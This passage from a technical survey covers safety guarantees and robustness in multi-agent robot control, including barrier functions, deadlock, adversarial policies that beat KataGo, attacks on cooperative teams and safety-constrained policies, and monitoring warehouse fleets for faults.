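A guarantee based on a model can fail if the model leaves something out. An abstract model that contains only the distance between two robots, like the one for the corridor, treats "both move right" as safe. But if the robot on the right is already against the end wall, it can't move, and the other drives into it. Adding the robots' positions to the model solves this but gives the software more states to check.

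Ahmad and colleagues point to robust barrier functions, which can allow for errors in the model. Their own barrier uses a simple formula for how a car moves, while the simulator uses a more detailed physics engine. A robust condition has to hold for every error up to a stated size. If each robot's real speed can differ from its commanded speed by 0.1 m/s, the highest closing speed the robots may command when they are 1.5 m apart falls from 0.42 to 0.22 m/s. The guarantee still depends on the error staying within that bound, and a patch of oil on the floor could cause a larger one.

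Sensing errors need a similar allowance. If a robot measures a distance of 1.5 m but the true distance is 1.4 m, the closing speed should be at most 0.34 m/s. A robot whose sensor can be wrong by 10 cm should therefore subtract 10 cm from every measurement. Guo and colleagues list errors in the estimated positions of neighbours among the causes of the remaining violations.

Position data that was correct when measured can be wrong by the time a robot acts on it. Suppose two robots close at 1.33 m/s and each acts on positions that are 0.2 seconds old. When the data indicate a distance of 3 m, the true distance is about 2.73 m, and the permitted closing speed is only 1.18 m/s. Each robot should therefore assume that the other has come as close as it could have during the delay. This requires a maximum delay, so a robot should treat any later message as a fault and slow down or stop. The gaps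 between control steps have a similar effect, which becomes smaller if the controller runs more often.

### Brakes that are too weak

The simple condition $dh/dt + \alpha h \ge 0$ does not account for the time a robot needs to change speed. With $\alpha = 4$ per second, it would let a robot approach a stationary obstacle at 2 m/s until they are 1.62 m apart. The robot is then 0.62 m from the 1 m safety distance, but it needs 1 m to stop if it brakes at 2 m/s², so it would still be moving at about 1.2 m/s when it reached the safety distance. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the robot slow down earlier but also slows traffic.

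Guo and colleagues instead increase the safety distance by

$$\delta = d_0 + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the closing speed, $a$ the available braking and $d_0$ a fixed margin. The formula adds the braking of both robots. Two warehouse robots driving at each other at 2 m/s each need 2.8 m to stop, and the second term supplies 2 m of this. The fixed margin $d_0$ would have to include the other 0.8 m, which they cover before they start to brake.

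This calculation again depends on the other robot braking. If its brakes fail, the first robot still takes one second to stop, and in that second the two cover 3 m between them. The other robot is then still moving at full speed. It would be more cautious to calculate the gaps as if only one robot brakes, which would make them larger.

### Deadlock and the absence of a safe action

A robot can satisfy almost any collision rule by never moving, so a safe robot may still fail its task. In Guo and colleagues' goal-covering task, the safety controller alone kept 97.6% of agents safe, but fewer than half completed the task, because agents often got stuck or took poor routes. Adding the learned policy raised success to 87.3%. When each agent had its own fixed goal, however, the learned policy raised success only from 71.0% to 71.9%, so learning can't be relied on to resolve deadlock.

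Designers can also include freedom from deadlock in the formal rule, as Adalat and colleagues did for two trains on a single track. The software then rejects any contract that could leave a train stuck. This solution is stronger but requires checking far more than the next move, which takes much more computation as the number of robots grows.

The hardest case is a state in which every action is unsafe. A robot moving on a flat floor controls its motion in two directions, so when it is at the edge of several distance limits, Guo and colleagues' method can satisfy at most two of them exactly. If three neighbours close in at once, the method finds the best compromise, which may violate all three limits slightly. The controller also considers only the nearest few neighbours, so a robot that suddenly becomes one of them may already be too close.

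A shield avoids such states by deleting them from its model in advance, which works as long as the system starts in a safe state and everything behaves as modeled. A person who steps out from behind a rack can put the robot in a state that was deleted or was never in the model. Limiting the number of robots in an area and slowing them near blind corners make this less likely.

The system still needs a fallback for when it happens. For a wheeled robot, the fallback is normally a protective stop that works independently of the shield. A shield that had to protect people by itself would be a safety function, and its failure rates would have to be known. The simulations by Adalat, Ahmad, Guo and their colleagues cannot establish those rates.

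## Opponents, faults and conditions absent from training

A policy can have a high average test score and still fail every time in some situation, because situations that rarely come up in the test hardly affect the average. A robust policy keeps working acceptably in such situations, for example when an opponent searches for its weaknesses or a teammate breaks down.

### Exploitability and adversarial policies

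In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of a policy $\pi$ is the most that any opponent can gain from it:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\sigma}\ u(\sigma, \pi) - v$$

Here $u(\sigma, \pi)$ is the average result of an opponent $\sigma$ against $\pi$, and $v$ is the result that the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, $v$ is 0. The three policies below do equally well against an opponent who picks moves at random, but a well-chosen opponent separates them:

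| Policy | Average result against random play | Average result against the best reply | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Rock 50%, paper 25%, scissors 25% | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody can compute the best reply in a game as large as Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible positions. Researchers instead train an opponent, called an adversarial policy, to beat the policy they are testing, called the victim. The victim stays fixed, so it becomes part of the environment. This removes the non-stationarity and reduces the task to an ordinary single-agent problem, which is much easier.

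The adversary's results give only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better-trained opponent might gain more. The victim may therefore still have a weakness even if the adversary fails to win.

Fixed policies are normal in physical products. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *SUB-PLAY*, point out that a manufacturer's robots may run the same policy for months or years between updates, so a weakness in one customer's robots affects every customer. A fixed policy is easier to test, but it is also easier to attack because it doesn't change.

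AlphaStar's training included league exploiters, agents that searched for weaknesses, but its matches against people did not measure what opponents could learn by playing it repeatedly. In OpenAI Five's public matches, 29 teams found ways to beat it.

### A Go program that amateurs could have corrected

The clearest evidence comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time of the study, learned mainly by playing against itself. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

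Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against frozen copies of KataGo. The researchers could see the network's output for any position but did not use its internal parameters. Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. When KataGo was given a hand-written rule about passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

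The team repeated the training against the corrected program and found a different weakness. The new adversary led KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which the program is much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits per move, which take over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

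The adversary was a poor Go player. KataGo beats professionals and the adversary beats KataGo, but amateurs beat the adversary, which is the rock-paper-scissors pattern again. Training the adversary still took a lot of computing, about 14% of what had gone into KataGo.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of a game it went on to lose. This estimate often fell only one move before the capture, so it would have been useless as a warning.

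A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online in over 90% of games, without a computer's help. Two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, had the same weakness. The trained adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but people later beat both with its strategy.

In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on this problem, a KataGo developer explains that ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play. The network does not generalize well enough from ordinary groups, so it misjudges even some rings that people find simple.

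### What later defences achieved

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The old adversary won none of 50 games against one of the resulting networks with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network with 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. One was KataGo's continued training on ring positions. Another alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds, so that the victim trained against one new adversary after another. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won:

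| Defence | Victim with 512 visits | Victim with 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | 91% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | — | 78% |

The two figures in a table row come from different adversaries, and the 56% was measured against a newer KataGo network than the 91%. Most of the adversaries still exploited rings of stones. The one that won 91% of its games used an unrelated two-stone trick, which worked less well when KataGo searched more.

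Adversarial training made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the victim lost only a few percent of its games against the earlier adversaries. The new adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But training that adversary took less than 5% of the computation used to train the victim, and training the one that won 42% at the highest setting took 26%. In the defence itself, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the victim to resist them.

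These results suggest only that a defender can block a known attack with little computation, and that blocking it gives little protection against a new search for attacks. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust, and they suggest ways to generate attacks with less computation, but they did not show that this would work.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says the program now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the research problem unsolved, because rings can combine with other features of a position in too many ways to cover with examples. In August 2026, KataGo began switching its main training run to transformer networks. The published win rates are for older networks, but the vision-transformer result gives little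 reason to expect a new architecture alone to remove the weakness.

### Attacking a team with a partial view

Go players see the whole board, but Ma and colleagues studied attackers that see only part of the scene and face a team. In their main task, a two-dimensional simulation, the attackers are fast prey and the victims are slower predators that cooperate to catch them. A second task adds food, a forest that hides the agents inside it, and a leading predator that can see everything and direct the others.

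The attackers had black-box access, so they could play against the predators repeatedly but had no access to the predators' networks. They also knew how many predators there were. SUB-PLAY trains a separate policy for each number of predators a prey agent might see, and shares experience among these policies because some cases are rare.

SUB-PLAY reduced the predators' performance to an average of between 52% and 59% of its normal level, depending on how the researchers limited the view. Performance here combines how often the predators made a catch with how often they collided with prey. The normal level is their performance against prey that move in a straight line and change direction after a collision.

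One test with two prey and three predators shows why the choice of test opponent matters. Each predator had a 25% chance of being hidden from the attackers.

| Prey policy | Episodes with a catch | Collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 90.0% | 12.6 |
| Self-play | 92.0% | 14.3 |
| Trained against the fixed predators, one policy for all views | 78.2% | 7.8 |
| SUB-PLAY | 57.9% | 3.1 |

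A developer who tested the predators only against self-play prey would have found nothing wrong. The SUB-PLAY prey tended to flee to the edge of the map at full speed, and attacks of this kind worked even when the prey received no information about the predators. Yet simple rule-based predators caught the SUB-PLAY prey in 31% of episodes, compared with 26% for prey moving in straight lines. The SUB-PLAY prey had adapted to particular opponents and had not become better at escaping in general.

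With one of the two learning algorithms, training the attack took 46 minutes on average, while training the predators had taken 32 hours. The attack was quick to train partly because the tasks were simple, so this result is not a guide to how long a similar attack on real robots would take.

Five rounds of retraining the predators against the attack did not remove the problem, and fine-tuning them during use helped only a little. Ma and colleagues also had the predators choose from several policies. This made almost no difference when the attackers had trained against all of the policies. When the attackers had access to only a third of them, the attack's effect fell by about 13% on average over 30 settings. It fell by 43% in one setting but rose slightly in a few others. Using varied policies therefore helps mainly if the operator can keep some of them hidden from the attacker, and it requires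 training and testing more policies.

### Interference with policies that learned safety limits

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests policies trained under safety limits, including those from MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. The attacker slightly alters what some agents observe but does not control their actions directly. To find the worst case, the study makes the demanding assumption that the attacker has white-box access to the global state, the policies and the critics.

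The simulated tasks covered walking, handling objects and driving through an intersection. In the object-handling task, six agents shared control of the robotic hands. The researchers picked up to three agents at random and changed each number in their observations by at most 0.06. They compared random noise with a designed attack that looked for harmful joint actions and allowed for the other agents' attempts to compensate. Each cell below gives reward first and safety cost second, with three agents affected:

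| Algorithm | No interference | Random noise | Designed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 619 / 0.0 | 597 / 0.0 | 627 / 21.4 |
| MACPO | 526 / 66.1 | 497 / 128.8 | 538 / 129.8 |
| WCMASAC | 633 / 7.2 | 610 / 8.1 | 635 / 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lagrangian | 543 / 26.9 | 502 / 46.9 | 552 / 46.8 |

The designed attack raised the safety cost for all four algorithms without lowering the reward, so an operator who monitored only completed work would not have noticed it. This is consistent with how constrained training works, since a safety limit often rules out actions that would bring more reward, and an error that pushes agents past the limit can therefore increase reward.

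The paper also derives an upper bound on the extra cost from a single altered step. The bound grows with the size of the alteration and with the square of the number of affected agents, so doubling that number quadruples the bound. The actual damage can be smaller than the bound, and in the experiments, larger alterations did not always cause more damage.

The attack needed about 0.6 seconds of computing per step in this task. Su and colleagues' soccer policy makes a new team decision every 0.2 seconds, so an attacker would need a faster version to use against similar soccer robots.

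### Faults without an attacker

Random noise resembles a crude sensor fault, so these results matter even if nobody attacks the system. Noise left MAPPO-Lagrangian's safety cost at zero but nearly doubled MACPO's, from 66.1 to 128.8, about as much as the designed attack did. HASAC-Lagrangian's cost rose by about three quarters. Costs varied a lot between runs, but the results still show that a policy can meet its limits with clean observations and do much worse with slightly wrong ones. A real sensor may also fail systematically, for instance by reporting every distance as 10 cm too long.

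Suppose robot 1 has learned to drive straight down the aisle because robot 2 always pulls into the bay. If robot 2 breaks down just before the bay, robot 1 drives up to it and waits indefinitely. Policies trained on small StarCraft battles often encounter the loss of teammates, because units die in nearly every battle. But dead units disappear from the map, so these battles don't include a broken teammate that blocks the way, as robot 2 does.

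Training rarely includes the robot breakdowns that are common in a fleet. If each robot breaks down once per 1,000 hours on average, a fleet of 100 has a breakdown every ten hours on average. A three-minute training episode with two robots covers 0.1 robot-hours, so at the same rate only 1 episode in 10,000 would include a breakdown.

Developers can add more breakdowns to the simulation, but this changes which policy training prefers. Suppose an ordinary policy and a cautious one, which leaves more space around each robot, complete these numbers of deliveries per hour:

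| Policy | All robots working | One robot broken down | Average if breakdowns take up 1% of the time | Average if they take up 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 20 | 99.2 | 96.0 |
| Cautious | 97 | 80 | 96.8 | 96.2 |

If breakdowns take up 1% of real working time, training at that rate selects the ordinary policy. Training with breakdowns 5% of the time selects the cautious one, which makes 2.4 fewer deliveries per hour on average but keeps the warehouse running when a robot fails. A robust objective, such as the one for Amazon's chutes, makes a similar trade-off by giving more weight to the worst cases its designers include.

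Communication faults can be harder to detect than breakdowns, because the last message from a silent robot still looks normal. Messages need a timestamp so that the receiver can tell old information from new. The policy also needs training with missing messages, or it may treat a silent robot's last reported position as current.

A policy can ignore even a correct signal if that signal seldom mattered in training. The two-stone trick in Go depended on a rule about repeating earlier positions, and KataGo received that rule as an input. According to the developer's comments on *Beyond the Board*, changing the rule did not change the network's predictions in positions where the rule decided the game. The rule is irrelevant in nearly all positions, so the network had apparently not learned when to use it. A warehouse policy could similarly learn to ignore an "aisle closed" signal that almost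 never affected its training runs.

A new warehouse layout can change many of these conditions at once. Krnjaic and colleagues retrained their order-picking policies for each warehouse, so their results do not show how a policy trained for one warehouse would perform in another.

### Unfamiliar teammates

Agents that train together can develop habits that work only within their own team. In Hanabi, players give each other hints about cards, and two agents can learn to treat a hint about red as "play your oldest card", while agents from another training run may use the same hint for something else. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues showed in 2020 that agents with excellent scores with their training partners could do badly with agents from separate runs of the same algorithm. Their remedy, other-play, randomly swaps equivalent features such as colours during training, so that agents cannot rely on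 arbitrary meanings.

In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested how well trained agents cooperate with people in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Agents trained by self-play did much better with copies of themselves than with people, whom they had not trained with. Training agents with a model of human play improved their results with people, but required recordings of people playing.

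In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues trained an agent to cooperate with people without using human recordings. They trained a group of self-play agents and kept earlier, less skilled versions of each. A new agent then learned to cooperate with all of them, and it did better with people in Overcooked than an agent trained only with itself. The drawback is that the whole group of partners has to be trained first.

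Su and colleagues report one robot soccer goal from a pass to a human teammate, but a single goal does not show how reliable such cooperation is. In a warehouse, an unfamiliar teammate could be a new employee, another company's robot, or a robot that missed the latest software update.

### Monitoring for unfamiliar conditions

No training set covers every fault, so a system also needs a way to notice when conditions have changed. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* suggests comparing the safety cost that the critic predicts with the cost that actually occurs, and watching for runs where cost rises while reward stays normal. The paper did not test such a monitor. The monitor would also need reliable measurements. If it gets a robot's distance to a person from the same faulty sensor as the policy, both will be wrong.

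False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. Suppose it checks each of 100 robots once a second for 20 hours a day, and raises a false alarm in 1 check out of 100,000. The fleet makes 7.2 million checks a day, so it gets about 72 false alarms. If each one stops a robot for two minutes, the fleet loses 2.4 robot-hours a day, and every stopped robot may block others. Requiring two alarms in a row before stopping a robot reduces the number of false stops but delays the response by a second, in which a robot at 2 m/s travels another 2 m.

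Instead of stopping completely, a robot that receives an implausible message could slow down, leave more space and switch to a simple right-of-way rule. A central planner could close the aisle around a silent robot and reroute the others. These responses reduce throughput somewhat, and developers have to test them with several robots in fallback mode at once, because one network failure can affect the whole fleet.

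### When nobody is trying to beat the robots

Exploitability by the attacks described above matters little in a closed warehouse, which normally has no hostile opponent. The Go adversary needed extensive practice against a copy of its victim, SUB-PLAY requires the attacker to control an opposing team, and the attack on constrained policies requires access to the robots' observations and networks. Pickers doing their ordinary work have no reason to search for the movement that most confuses a robot.

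KataGo's history partly supports the reply. Many players had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before their study. A severe weakness can evidently go years without causing trouble if ordinary use seldom reaches it. But years of good results do not rule out such a weakness, and a warehouse can reach unfamiliar conditions by accident. For example, a holiday rush could coincide with a blocked aisle and two robots that have stopped communicating.

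Adversarial training methods can still help test such a warehouse. Developers can train a policy to control simulated pickers and faults, rewarding it for causing near-collisions. They would have to keep its behavior realistic, for example by limiting walking speed to 1.6 m/s and allowing no more than two breakdowns at a time. Each failure it finds is a specific case for developers to correct. Because the search targets rare combinations, its results don't show how often these cases would occur at work, so developers would still need operating data to estimate the risk.
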